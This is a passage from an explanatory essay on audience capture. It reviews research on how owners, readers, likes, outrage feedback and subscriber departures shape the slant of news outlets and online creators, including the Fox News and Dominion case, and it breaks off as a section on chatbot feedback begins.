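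Changes of ownership give a more direct test, because the audience stays the same. Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the largest owners of local television stations in the United States, has a conservative reputation and requires its stations to run some centrally produced segments. On 1 September 2017 it completed its purchase of 14 Bonten Media Group stations, ten of which had their own news programmes. Martin and the political scientist Joshua McCrain compared these stations with others in the same markets, before and after the sale.

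After the purchase, the stations gave national politics about three percentage points more of their news time than their competitors' trend would have predicted, an increase equal to a quarter of the average share. Much of that time came from local politics. The stations had leaned slightly left before, but their language about national politics moved right by about one standard deviation across local stations.

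Viewers showed no sign of having wanted this. The newly bought stations lost about 600 households from a typical audience of 25,000, which is too small to distinguish from no change, and the estimate rules out a gain of more than about 700. Stations that Sinclair already owned had about 7,000 fewer households than competitors in the same markets, though they may have been less popular before Sinclair bought them. The data on the newly bought stations cover only about three months after the sale, so they can't show whether viewers left later.

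Sinclair's motive may have been partly to save money, since a segment made once and sent to a hundred stations costs much less per station than local reporting. The stations also increased their coverage of the scandals around President Trump, which a purely political owner would have had reason to avoid. But a conservative segment has the same effect on viewers whether the owner airs it out of conviction or to save money.

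*Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) studied 216 purchases by three companies. Sinclair reduced coverage of local places and politicians by around 10 per cent, Nexstar increased it by a similar amount, and Gray made no significant difference. The companies are similar in size and structure, so the changes depended on the particular owner rather than on conglomerate ownership in general. Viewers barely reacted to any of these changes. After a Sinclair purchase, the data rule out a fall in audience of more than about 2.7 per cent.

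This study is about how local the news was rather than its political slant, but how strongly viewers react matters for both. An owner who would lose a third of the audience by ignoring its tastes has a strong reason to follow them, while one who would lose 2 per cent has little. Local television news also includes weather, sport and crime reports, so viewers who dislike its politics may keep watching for the rest. Audiences can therefore prefer news they agree with and still put only weak pressure on a supplier to provide it.

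### Readers whose politics another outlet has changed

Gentzkow and Shapiro treated newspapers as responding to their readers' politics. Widmer and colleagues asked what happens to local newspapers when a television channel changes those politics. They scored the openings of 15.1 million articles published in 718 newspapers between 2005 and 2008, again by comparing them with speeches in Congress, and used Fox's channel number as Martin and Yurukoglu did.

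Where households watched more Fox because of its channel number, the local newspaper moved right. One standard deviation of extra viewing, about two hours a month per household, moved a newspaper's slant by about half a standard deviation, or slightly more than a tenth of the gap between Republican and Democratic speeches in Congress. Averaging the articles' raw scores instead of counting the share that leaned Republican gave smaller estimates, and one of the three was no longer statistically significant.

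Newspapers could have moved right because they copied Fox, because Fox persuaded their journalists, or because it persuaded their readers. Copying can't be the whole explanation, since stories about local schools and hospitals also moved right, and Fox doesn't cover those. The change took several years to appear, as did Fox's effect on voting, and it was larger in counties where voters had moved more. Widmer and colleagues think Fox most likely influenced newspapers through their readers, although they say they can't cleanly separate the influence of readers from that of journalists and owners.

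They also compared the size of their estimate with earlier work. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that by 2008 Fox had added 6.34 points to the Republican presidential vote. If newspaper slant moves 0.375 standard deviations for every 10 points of Republican vote, this would move newspapers by 0.24 standard deviations, about half of what they found. The gap may not mean much, because the margin of error around their estimate runs from about 0.16 to 0.82, a range that includes 0.24.

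If slant reaches newspapers through their readers, it is demand-driven, but another outlet has shaped the demand. In the invented town from the first section, the editor would be following her readers' preferences, which were influenced by a television channel. Her sales figures would show that people now preferred the other front page, but not that the channel had changed their preference.

### Accuracy or agreement

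None of these studies can show whether readers choose like-minded newspapers because they enjoy agreement or because they think those papers are more accurate. The economists Felix Chopra, Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth ran experiments to try to separate these motives.

*The Demand for News* (2024) gave American participants information that led some to think a news outlet was biased to the right, some to think it was biased to the left, and some to think it was unbiased. It then offered everyone a newsletter with articles from that outlet. People who care only about accuracy should want the newsletter less if they think the outlet is biased in either direction, while people who care only about agreement should want it more if they think the bias favours their side.

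Participants wanted the newsletter less when it was biased against their politics, and about as much as before when it was biased in their favour. This is what would happen if people valued both accuracy and agreement. Bias against their politics reduces both, while bias in their favour reduces accuracy but increases agreement, and the two effects roughly cancel out. A model fitted to these choices gave the two motives similar importance.

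An earlier experiment, *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?* (2022), offered Democrats a newsletter about an economic relief plan, which was described to some of them as fact-checked. When the stories came from a source on their own side, fact-checking made people think the newsletter was more accurate but had little effect on overall demand. Moderate Democrats wanted it more, and strongly ideological ones wanted it less. When the stories came from a source on the other side, fact-checking raised demand among both groups.

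The strongly ideological Democrats turned down more accurate news, which is hard to explain if people read like-minded news only because they think it is more accurate. But little is at stake when someone decides whether to sign up for a newsletter in an online study, and people may choose differently when they pay for a newspaper every month or rely on it for a decision.

### When most newspapers were partisan

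Readers' preference for news that agrees with them doesn't always produce partisan newspapers. In *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (2006), Gentzkow, Edward Glaeser and Claudia Goldin studied American newspapers between 1870 and 1920. Over that period, the share of urban dailies that called themselves independent of a political party rose from 11 to 62 per cent. Loaded words such as "slander" became less common in political coverage, and scandal reporting became more informative.

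Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin attribute much of this to changes in the newspaper business. Wood pulp made paper cheaper, faster presses made large print runs possible, and cities grew. In 1870, a newspaper could earn a good part of its income from a political party, through government printing contracts and jobs for its editor. As potential readers became more numerous and each one more profitable, the party's support became worth less than the customers it drove away.

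Suppose a partisan newspaper in a small city can sell to 6,000 households, making a yearly profit of one dollar from each, and gets $5,000 a year from party printing work. An independent newspaper could sell to 8,000 households but would get no printing work. The partisan newspaper earns $11,000 and the independent one $8,000. If the city quadruples in size and cheaper production raises the profit per household to two dollars, the partisan newspaper earns $53,000 and the independent one $64,000.

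The evidence for this explanation is mostly that these changes happened together, but other things also changed in those fifty years, including readers' education and journalists' training. The explanation also fits the theory in the previous section, in which a newspaper without rivals does best near the middle of its market. A publisher who stopped supporting her party in 1900 may have had readers with the same political tastes as in 1870, but by then she could earn more by selling to people on both sides.

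## How audience rewards change what online creators make

Newspaper editors learn what readers want slowly, from circulation figures and cancellations. Online creators see views, likes and comments on each post, often within minutes, so they have many more chances to adapt. Psychologists call this kind of adaptation reward learning and have studied it in animals for decades.

For audience capture to occur, rewards must change what a creator makes, not just how much, and the audience must have preferred the new kind of content before the creator started making it. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions separately, and mostly on ordinary social media users or politicians, so there is much less evidence on creators who make a living from a large online audience.

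Most creators' income also depends on attention, which makes it hard to tell whether they are working for money or approval. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* quotes a forecast that sponsorship will provide 59 per cent of American creators' social media revenue in 2026, and the platforms' own payments 24.4 per cent. It also cites a study of Reddit by Srinivasan (2024), in which anonymous users' posting responded strongly to attention even though they had little chance of earning money or a reputation.

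### Likes and the timing of posts

Laboratory rats press a lever faster when food comes more often, because a slow rat then misses more food. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to people who post pictures for likes. Someone whose posts bring many likes loses more by waiting, so she would be expected to post again sooner.

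Lindström and colleagues turned this into a rule for the gap between posts. Let τ be the gap before the latest post, R the likes it received, R̄ the person's running estimate of her average reward, and C the effort that posting costs her. After each post, she compares the likes with what she gave up to get them:

δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

C/τ is higher when posts come in quick succession, because posting three times in a day is more work than posting three times in three days. R̄τ is the reward she missed while waiting. A positive δ means that the post went better than expected. She then updates two things:

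new R̄ = R̄ + αδ

new policy = policy + α × (this gap − the previous gap) × δ

The policy is her tendency to wait a long or short time, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The model draws her next gap at random from a distribution with an average of e^(policy − αR̄).

Suppose a gardener last waited two days between posts, her effort cost is 4, and she expects one like a day. This time she waits four days and gets 7 likes, so δ is 7 − 1 − 4 = 2, where 1 is the effort cost divided by the four days and 4 is the number of likes she expected in that time. Because δ is positive after a longer wait, her average gap grows by about a fifth with a learning rate of 0.05. If she had received 3 likes, δ would be −2 and her average gap would shrink by about 18 per cent. Her δ is highest when the gap is √(C/R̄), where C is the effort cost and R̄ is the number of likes she expects per day. This gap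 is two days when she expects one like a day and one day when she expects four.

Lindström and colleagues fitted this rule to 851,946 Instagram posts by 2,039 people and to 190,721 picture posts by 2,127 members of three forums, two about fashion and one about gardening. On Instagram, it described about 70 per cent of users better than a model in which likes had no effect. When a user's estimated reward was relatively high, the gap before their next post was about 18 per cent (roughly eight hours) shorter. On the forums, where people have less to gain financially, the gap was 8 to 18 per cent shorter.

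Something else, such as a good month in the garden, might lead people both to post more often and to receive more likes. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Participants thought the likes came from other users, but the researchers set the numbers, giving each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when they were getting fewer likes.

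This is good evidence that likes affect how often people post, but it doesn't show whether they affect what people post, a question Lindström and colleagues leave to future research. They also found that Instagram users with more followers seemed to get less satisfaction from each like, and that participants with more followers reacted less to likes in the experiment. Large creators may therefore be less sensitive to a given number of likes than these averages suggest, although they also receive many more likes.

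Frequent posters may also rely on habit. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of how 2,696 Twitter users timed their posts. The best model combined reward learning with a tendency to keep posting at the recent pace regardless of likes, and it fitted better than the model of Lindström and colleagues. People who posted more often relied more on habit, but posting frequency explained only about 1 per cent of the differences between users.

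In the larger of the two samples, the median user had 350 followers and received about one like per post. An audience that small can hardly capture anyone, so these results describe a general human tendency and don't show how strong it is in people with a million followers.

### Approval and outrage

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, examines moral outrage on Twitter to find out whether approval changes content. The researchers counted a tweet as outrage if its author reacted to a perceived moral violation with emotions such as anger or disgust and either blamed someone or wanted them punished. They trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets about five controversies, and it identified outrage about as reliably as expert annotators.

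They then collected the tweet histories of 7,331 people, 12.7 million tweets in total. Half of these people had tweeted about the 2018 hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. The other half had tweeted about a 2017 incident in which a passenger was dragged off a United Airlines plane, and were on average less politically engaged. The researchers tested whether the likes and shares a person got for expressing outrage one day predicted how much outrage that person expressed the next day. They controlled for how often the person tweeted, how many followers they had, their outrage over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets.

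When feedback for a user's outrage doubled, they expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on their next day of tweeting. Someone who usually writes ten outraged tweets a day would write about a quarter of a tweet more. Brady and colleagues argue that such effects can add up over time and could be larger for political leaders, whose feedback can rise by far more than 100 per cent. But the estimate covers only a single day's response, so it can't show how much a person's outrage would change over several years.

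The effect was smaller in people who had been tweeting longer. They may have already adjusted to what their followers like, in which case the estimate understates how much approval has changed them. Or people who keep tweeting for years may have been less sensitive to feedback from the start.

A big news story could also produce this pattern without any learning, because people might get many likes for outrage on Monday and still be angry about the same story on Tuesday. The results were similar in analyses that accounted for events on particular days, which makes this explanation less likely.

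Unexpectedly high feedback predicted more outrage in both groups, but unexpectedly low feedback had no consistent effect. Brady and colleagues suggest that this is because platforms display likes prominently, while people may not notice when likes are missing. If so, likes could lead a creator to express more outrage, and a lack of likes might not reverse the change. Disapproval may not correct creators either. Lindström and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote worse posts after receiving negative evaluations, the opposite of what learning theory predicts.

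Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments, each with 120 people. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented network. In one version, three-quarters of the tweets expressed outrage, and in the other none did. Participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with instructions to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more often over time. In the second, the kind of tweet that participants had mostly seen while scrolling earned more likes, and people learned to post neutral tweets when those did better. The experiments show that people can work out what an audience rewards when they are told to try, but someone who uses Twitter to argue about politics may care less about likes.

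People seem to copy the tone around them as well as repeat what earns approval. In the experiments, participants who had seen a feed full of outrage tended to choose an outraged tweet on their first turn, before they had received any likes, and later feedback affected them less. Likewise, Twitter users in politically more extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after allowing for their own politics, and responded less to feedback. A podcaster who spends his days reading posts by people like his fans could therefore come to sound like them without any reward, and an outsider might mistake this for audience capture.

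All these results concern what people express. Brady and colleagues didn't measure whether people felt more outraged. They suggest that social media may separate expressing outrage from feeling it, much as Perry says his on-screen character was separate from him.

### Who moves first on YouTube

Even if creators respond to approval, they may influence their audiences more than their audiences influence them. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2025) studied the direction of influence among people whose views become more extreme. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again in August 2022, and obtained a record of what participants watched on YouTube in between.

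Each participant was asked about two issues, chosen at random from race, abortion, immigration, vaccines and climate change. For each issue, they rated four statements on a seven-point scale, such as whether they would support an organization that fights for their beliefs even if it sometimes breaks the law. Chandio and Nithyanand then took the larger of each person's two changes between the surveys. They classified 158 people as more extreme because this change was more than one standard deviation above the average, and 855 as unchanged because it was within one standard deviation of it. Dropping people with fewer than 50 recorded videos left 52 in the more extreme group and 286 in the unchanged group.

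The first group may include people whose views didn't change, because anyone's answers vary a little from one survey to the next and taking the larger of two changes favours increases.

Chandio and Nithyanand used psychologists' word lists to measure six kinds of language in the videos' titles and transcripts. The more extreme group watched videos with 6.8 per cent more anger and 13 per cent more grievance than the unchanged group. However, judging by the quarterly figures, anger in the videos they watched fell by about a quarter over the year, while it rose by about a tenth in the unchanged group. This suggests that a growing appetite for anger did not make these people more extreme.

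The researchers also identified the channels that the more extreme group watched most intensively. For each channel with at least ten viewers in the sample, they divided the average number of views per group member who watched it by the average for all channels. A channel would score 3 if those members watched an average of 15 of its videos and the average for all channels was 5. The researchers found 34 "high-affinity" channels with scores above 1.5 and 203 "low-affinity" channels with scores below 1. Videos from the high-affinity channels contained 39.8 per cent more anger, 13.7 per cent more language about power, 7.5 per cent more negativity and 6.5 per cent more grievance.

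These differences may have little to do with extremism. About 70 per cent of the high-affinity channels were news channels, including CNN, Fox and MSNBC, compared with 34 per cent of the low-affinity channels, a group that also included the *Kelly Clarkson Show*. News about wars and abortion bans will contain more anger than a celebrity talk show. The score also favours channels that upload many videos a day, because a regular viewer has more to watch. It doesn't show whether the unchanged group watched the same channels just as much.

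To find out whether creators or viewers changed first, Chandio and Nithyanand used Granger tests, which measure whether past values of one series help predict another. For example, a researcher can predict the anger in today's viewing from the anger in the previous three days' viewing, then add the anger in the previous three days' uploads. If the addition improves the prediction by more than chance would explain, uploads are said to "Granger-cause" viewing. Chandio and Nithyanand ran the tests in both directions for each group, using the channels that the group watched intensively. The upload series left out any video that participants had watched, so that no video appeared in both series.

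The table gives each test's F statistic, which is higher when the added series improves the prediction more clearly. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and brackets show the number of past days used.

| Language | More extreme group: uploads predict viewing | More extreme group: viewing predicts uploads | Unchanged group: uploads predict viewing | Unchanged group: viewing predicts uploads |
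|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3.20* (3) | 3.38* (3) | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| Grievance | 1.63 | 2.08 | 1.78 | 1.51 |
| Power | 2.77* (5) | 0.92 | 1.62 | 0.74 |
| Negativity | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 2.58* (5) |
| In-group | 1.89 | 1.78 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Out-group | 3.79* (5) | 1.02 | 0.08 | 3.22* (5) |

In the more extreme group, uploads predicted viewing for anger, power and out-group language (words about people on the other side), while viewing predicted uploads only for anger. Chandio and Nithyanand conclude that creators mostly lead these viewers, but that influence runs in both directions for anger, which is consistent with audience capture. They also say that viewers seem to have the stronger influence on anger. The two F statistics are almost equal, though, and an F statistic doesn't measure the size of an influence.

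The group whose views stayed the same complicates this interpretation. Their viewing predicted uploads for two of the six kinds, negativity and out-group language, while uploads didn't predict their viewing for any. Taken at face value, the results show viewers leading creators more often in this group than among people who became more extreme.

Chandio and Nithyanand acknowledge that their tests can't establish cause. For example, an outside event can affect both uploads and viewing. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, news channels could upload angry coverage within hours, and many viewers would have watched it over the next few days. Uploads would then predict viewing even if the war had caused both changes.

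Creators can also anticipate what their audience wants. The editor in the invented town might print a long election guide on Thursday because she knows readers will want one at the weekend. The guide comes before the surge in reading, so a Granger test could suggest that the newspaper led its readers, although she printed it only because of the interest she anticipated.

The sample is also small. CNN doesn't change its programmes because of what 52 people watch, so these people can at best stand in for a much larger audience with similar habits. About one of the 24 tests would be significant by chance even if there were no real effect, and probably more, because the researchers reported the number of past days that gave the strongest result for each test. The tests also looked back no more than five days, so they could miss a creator who drifts over three years.

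### Legislators and their supporters

Like creators, politicians depend on keeping an audience for their careers, and many post every day. In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) compared 651,116 tweets that members of the US Congress sent in 2013 and 2014 with tweets by 10,000 supporters of each party, 10,000 people who followed major news outlets, and about 25,000 randomly chosen American users. Supporters were people who followed at least three members of Congress from one party and none from the other.

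The researchers used a topic model, a program that clusters words that tend to appear together, to track how much each group talked about 46 political issues each day. They then predicted each group's attention to an issue from the attention of every group, including 36 large media outlets, over the previous seven days. This extends the idea behind a Granger test to several groups at once.

If Republican supporters' attention to an issue jumps from zero to 10 per cent in a day, the model predicts that Republicans in Congress will give it about 3 percentage points more attention in total over the next 15 days. If Republicans in Congress raise the issue first, their supporters add only about 1.25 points. Democrats in Congress also followed their own supporters more than any other group. Members of both parties responded less to the random sample, with Democrats adding about 2 points and Republicans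 about 1.5.

This is stronger evidence of following than the YouTube results, partly because the groups are much larger. But it doesn't mean supporters determine most of what politicians talk about. Members of Congress discuss politics far more than their supporters do, so they are more likely to make a jump of 10 points. The media also predicted changes in everyone else's attention better than the other groups predicted changes in the media's. Supporters may often react to a news story a day before their representatives do, and Barberá and colleagues call their analysis descriptive for reasons like this.

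The study also measures which issues politicians discuss, not what they say about them. A Republican who tweets about a scandal at the tax agency because his supporters are angry about it may already have held the opinion he expresses. This is the modest kind of capture that Weiss described, in which the audience influences a speaker's choice of subjects. The results don't show that supporters change politicians' positions, which is closer to what people usually mean when they say a commentator has been captured.

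### Following and leading

Viewers can only reward a video that already exists, so even a completely captured creator's uploads would predict viewing. Chandio and Nithyanand's finding that uploads came first in more cases therefore isn't evidence against capture. A more informative test is whether viewers' reactions predict what the creator does next, and the YouTube evidence that they do is limited to anger in one group and two kinds of language in the other.

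Audiences can also shift toward some channels without changing what any creator makes. Suppose that 100 channels have 1,000 viewers each, and 20 of the channels have angry hosts. If those 20 channels triple their audiences and the others stay the same, the share of viewers watching angry hosts rises from 20 to 43 per cent, even though no host has said anything different. If a few of the angry hosts then become famous, people may wrongly assume that their audiences made them angry.

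The best evidence for adaptation comes from the experiments, because researchers controlled the rewards. People posted sooner when they got more likes, and they could learn to choose content that others approved of. But these effects appeared within a single session, among people with little to lose. A creator who depends on her audience for income has a stronger reason to adapt, while one with a large following and settled habits may hardly notice a change in likes. The evidence doesn't show which of these matters more, so the results can't be used to estimate how much a typical full-time creator changes her content to suit her audience.

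A better test would change real creators' rewards for long enough to see whether their content follows. A platform could pick half of a group of political channels at random, show them to more moderate viewers for a year without telling the creators, and compare their later videos with those of the other half. If the chosen channels became more moderate than the others, the change would have to come from the new viewers' reactions, because the choice was random. Martin and Yurukoglu used cable channel numbers in a similar way, but to measure how a channel changes its viewers.

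## How departures change the audience that does the rewarding

The studies of likes, outrage and congressional tweets treat the audience as a fixed group whose reactions influence a creator. But people also leave, and a newspaper's slant can then shift without any reader changing their mind, because the editor is following a different set of readers.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of leaving in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work. When customers leave, managers can see from falling revenue that something is wrong, but not what it is. They can learn that from complaints, but the people who care most about quality, and who would complain most effectively, are often the first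 to go. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which served its customers badly for years despite competition from lorries. He thought the competition had made the service worse, because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries and the railway could rely on public money to replace their fares.

Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, tested part of this theory with tweets to major American airlines. They argue that customers are more likely to complain in markets with few competitors, and found that people tweeted at airlines more when service got worse. If the same holds for media, a YouTube viewer with thousands of other channels will usually leave without saying why.

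### A hundred readers and one outlet

In this illustration with invented numbers, an outlet has 100 readers, half at −1 on a political scale and half at 1. The outlet starts at 0.1, a slight lean to the right. In each round, a reader stays with probability 1 − d/2, where d is the distance between the reader and the outlet. Readers who leave never return, and nobody new arrives. The editor then moves the outlet to the average position of the remaining readers.

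In the first round, the readers at 1 are 0.9 away from the outlet, and 55 per cent of them stay. The readers at −1 are 1.1 away, and 45 per cent stay. The audience is no longer balanced, with an expected 27.5 readers on the right and 22.5 on the left, and its average position is 5/50, or 0.1. The outlet stays where it is for now.

| Round | Readers left at −1 | Readers left at 1 | All readers left | Share staying that round | Outlet's position afterwards |
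|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 | | 0.10 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 50 | 50.0% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 15.1 | 25 | 50.5% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 13 | 52.0% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 57.3% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 92.5% | 1.00 |

From the second round on, both camps lose the same number of readers. In round two, for example, 45 per cent of the 27.5 readers on the right leave, and so do 55 per cent of the 22.5 on the left, which is about 12.4 in each case. The right therefore keeps its lead of five readers while the total shrinks, so the lead becomes a larger share of the audience. After the first round, the outlet's position always equals that share, 5 divided by the number of readers left, so it can't reach 0.5 until only ten remain.

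No reader changed position, and the outlet moved right only because it happened to start at 0.1 rather than −0.1. It finishes at 1, which would suit the 50 original readers who held that position, but 45 of them had already left because they found it too moderate.

The share of readers staying rises from 50 per cent to more than 92 per cent while 95 of the 100 readers leave, so a manager who watched only that share would think things were going well.

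### Retention that rises without anyone becoming loyal

Real subscription businesses show the same misleading improvement in retention. *How to Project Customer Retention* (Fader and Hardie, 2007) uses twelve years of data from an unnamed subscription business. In its regular segment, 63 per cent of customers stayed through the first year. Among those still there after eleven years, about 95 per cent stayed through the twelfth, but by the end of that year only 17 of every 100 original customers remained. Managers usually explain such figures by saying customers grow more loyal as they get to know the product.

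Fader and Hardie showed that the figures don't require anyone to become more loyal. In their model, each customer has a fixed probability of cancelling every year, and this probability differs from one customer to another. The customers most likely to cancel go early, which leaves a group that is less likely to cancel. If the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1 that two numbers, α and β, describe, the share staying in year t is

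(β + t − 1) / (α + β + t − 1)

This share rises every year. Fader and Hardie estimated α at 0.704 and β at 1.182 for the regular segment from the first seven years of data. With these values, the formula gives 63 per cent for the first year and 95 per cent for the twelfth. It overestimates the number of customers left after twelve years by only 2 per cent.

The customers who remain are also worth more, which gives a supplier a commercial reason to listen to them. In *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting*, Fader and Hardie (2010) imagine 10,000 customers who each pay $100 a year. A third have a 90 per cent chance of renewing each year, and the rest have a 50 per cent chance. After four renewals, 2,604 customers are left, about 84 per cent of them from the group more likely to renew, and the yearly retention rate has climbed from 63 to 80 per cent. With future income discounted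 at 10 per cent a year, a remaining customer is worth $430 on average, compared with $226 for a new one. A publisher who reasons this way will care most about pleasing long-standing subscribers, a group that no longer resembles the original subscribers.

The good fit of the 2007 model doesn't prove that individual customers never change. Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018) extended it in *"How to project customer retention" revisited* so that each person's probability of leaving can rise or fall over time, and some real customers probably stay out of growing habit. A rising retention rate fits both explanations. Biologists have the same problem with animals. *Interacting effects of unobserved heterogeneity and individual stochasticity in the life history*, a study of a seabird called the southern fulmar, divides the birds into groups whose life expectancies differ by a factor of up to 1.75.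 The short-lived birds die first, so a generation's survival rate can appear to change with age partly because the longer-lived birds are left.

The customers in Fader and Hardie's model differ only in how likely they are to leave. A newspaper's slant can drift only if readers' likelihood of leaving also depends on their opinions, as it does in the illustration with 100 readers.

### When a small lean grows

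The runaway drift in that illustration depends heavily on how the readers' views are distributed. If they are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and nothing else changes, the outlet moves from 0.1 to 0.03 in the first round, because the audience is still nearly balanced. It then rises slowly and levels off at about 0.05, half its original lean. By the sixth round about 28 readers remain, most of them moderates. The share of readers who stay each round still rises, from 75 to 86 per cent, so a manager couldn't use that figure to tell a drifting outlet from a stable one.

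Even a fairly small group of moderates can keep an outlet near the middle. They are the readers closest to it there, so they are the most likely to stay, and they keep its average position from moving far to either side. Suppose that 40 readers stand at −1, 20 at 0 and 40 at 1. The outlet again starts at 0.1, falls to 0.07, rises to 0.09 by the third round and then heads back toward the middle. After five rounds it is at 0.06, and 16 of its 19 remaining readers are moderates. Without moderates, whichever of the two opposed camps gets slightly ahead takes over.

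A small lean can also grow in an evenly spread audience if moderates are no more likely to stay than other readers on average, and readers with stronger views react more to the lean. Suppose a reader stays with a probability of (1 + xy)/2, where x is the outlet's position and y is the reader's. A reader at 0 then leaves half the time whatever the outlet's position, perhaps because of a high price or dull news. When the outlet is at 0.1, a reader at 1 stays 55 per cent of the time and a reader at −1 stays 45 per cent of the time. The outlet's lean first drops to 0.03, as before, but then grows by about a third each round. It passes 0.1 in the fifth round and reaches 0.14 in the sixth, when fewer than two in every 100 readers are left.

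Extreme supporters can also gain influence by complaining. Hirschman used this to explain why the Republican Party nominated Barry Goldwater, a very conservative candidate, in 1964. The party's most committed supporters had no other party to go to, but they had every reason to argue, volunteer and organize inside it, and Hirschman thought this was how they got their candidate. If voters could influence a party only by leaving, the party would have ignored these supporters.

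Most outlets also gain readers, and the result depends on who the newcomers are. In the example with two camps of 50, suppose that a new reader replaces each one who leaves. If half the newcomers come from each camp, the outlet settles at 0.05 in the first round and stays there, because the five-reader lead no longer grows in proportion to the audience. If the newcomers are like the readers who stayed, perhaps because people recommend the outlet to friends who agree with them, its position follows the table from 0.10 to 1.00, but it has 100 readers the whole time. In that case, the outlet loses nothing by drifting, and the editor can't detect the drift from circulation or the retention rate. For a chatbot company that retrains its model on ratings from the users who stay, the effect would likewise depend on who its new users are.

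### Fox News after the Arizona call

On election night in November 2020, Fox News was the first news organization to project that Joe Biden would win Arizona. The projection was correct, but it infuriated Donald Trump and his supporters. Trump attacked the channel and encouraged his fans to watch Newsmax and OANN, two smaller right-wing channels (Michigan Public, 2025). Newsmax's prime-time audience rose from 58,000 in the week before the election to 568,000 in the week after, according to *‘Weak ratings make good journalists do bad things’* (Bauder, 2023). Fox, which had led the news ratings for most of two decades, fell from first to third by Biden's inauguration in January.

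Fox's guests and some of its hosts spread the false claim that Dominion Voting Systems, which makes voting machines, had rigged the election. Dominion sued for $1.6 billion, and its lawyers obtained private messages between Fox's executives and hosts. Few other suppliers' worries about losing an audience have become public in such detail. Five days after the election, Rupert Murdoch, who founded the channel, told its chief executive, Suzanne Scott, that Fox was "getting creamed by CNN". The host Tucker Carlson warned his producer that an alternative like Newsmax "could be devastating to us". Scott discussed how to regain viewers' trust with Lachlan Murdoch, Rupert's son and the head of the parent company. emptywheel's *Dominion just gave Jack Smith useful evidence* (2023) reproduces the part of the court filing that describes her plan to promote the channel's stars and "plant flags letting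 the viewers know we hear them and respect them".

Some of this concern reached the newsroom. An executive complained that the anchor Neil Cavuto was damaging the brand when he cut away from a press conference where Trump's press secretary was making unsupported allegations. When the reporter Jacqui Heinrich tweeted that there was no evidence of voting systems having changed votes, Carlson wanted Fox to fire her, and her tweet later disappeared. Bauder takes both episodes from Dominion's filing.

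In that filing, Dominion (2023) argued that Fox had cared more about its falling audience than about the truth. It listed 20 false statements on six programmes, 19 of which Fox aired after Dominion had told it that such claims were untrue. Fox's fact-checkers had called the claims incorrect, and Carlson had privately called them "ludicrous". On air, he said that Sidney Powell, the lawyer making them, had never produced evidence, but he didn't say that he thought she was lying. As with Perry's on-screen character, what these hosts broadcast differed from what they believed. Fox replied that it had reported newsworthy allegations by a president and his lawyers, and that Dominion had taken quotations out of context.

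A Delaware judge found before the trial that Fox had defamed Dominion. In April 2023, as the trial was about to begin, Fox agreed to pay $787.5 million to settle, so no jury decided why Fox had aired the claims. Smartmatic, another voting company, was still suing Fox for $2.7 billion over similar claims in December 2025, according to Michigan Public.

The messages are strong evidence that people at the top of Fox feared losing viewers to a rival. These people were writing to each other at the time and had no reason to exaggerate their fear for a court. The evidence that this fear made Fox air the claims is weaker. Dominion's lawyers chose which messages to quote, and they needed to show a motive. Some hosts may have wanted to help Trump regardless of ratings. A sitting president's claim that someone stole an election is also news, so even a channel with no fear of Newsmax would have had to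 cover it somehow.

The case is also not an example of the composition effect. Viewers who left for Newsmax were probably more devoted to Trump than those who stayed, so Fox's remaining audience should have become more moderate. If Fox had followed only that audience, as the editor does in the illustration, it would have moved toward the centre. Instead, its executives tried to win back the viewers who had left. They could do this because Nielsen, which measures American television audiences, reports how many people watch each channel, including rivals, whereas a newsletter writer doesn't get a weekly count of where former subscribers went.

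A supplier that fears exit may also follow a minority of its audience. In an invented example, a channel has two million moderate viewers and one million who insist that the election was stolen. If it airs the claim, 2 per cent of the moderates leave, a loss of 40,000 viewers. If it rejects the claim, 30 per cent of the others leave, a loss of 300,000. The channel keeps more viewers by airing the claim, although two-thirds of its audience would prefer that it didn't. Because the channel acts before the 300,000 leave, outsiders never see the departures it feared if it succeeds in keeping them.

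The ratings can't show exactly how many viewers Fox lost over the Arizona call. A ranking also depends on rivals, and CNN may have gained viewers because its own audience wanted to follow the election result and the disputes afterward. Some conservatives may also have stopped watching the news because their candidate lost. Fox regained first place after Biden took office, which Bauder attributes to a sharper move to the right. Viewers may also have returned because the anger over Arizona had faded, or because people watch more political news when they oppose the president.

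Viewers of stations that Sinclair bought hardly reacted when their news moved right, while many Fox viewers seem to have left within days over a single accurate projection. One likely reason is that Fox viewers had chosen the channel for its politics. They also had a similar channel to switch to, and the president was telling them to switch.

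## How feedback from users changes a chatbot

Fox's executives could respond to a bad week of ratings by changing the next evening's programme, but a chatbot's underlying model doesn't change from day to day. Users' reactions affect it only when the developer trains a new version on them or uses them to choose which of several finished versions to release.

### From reactions to scores

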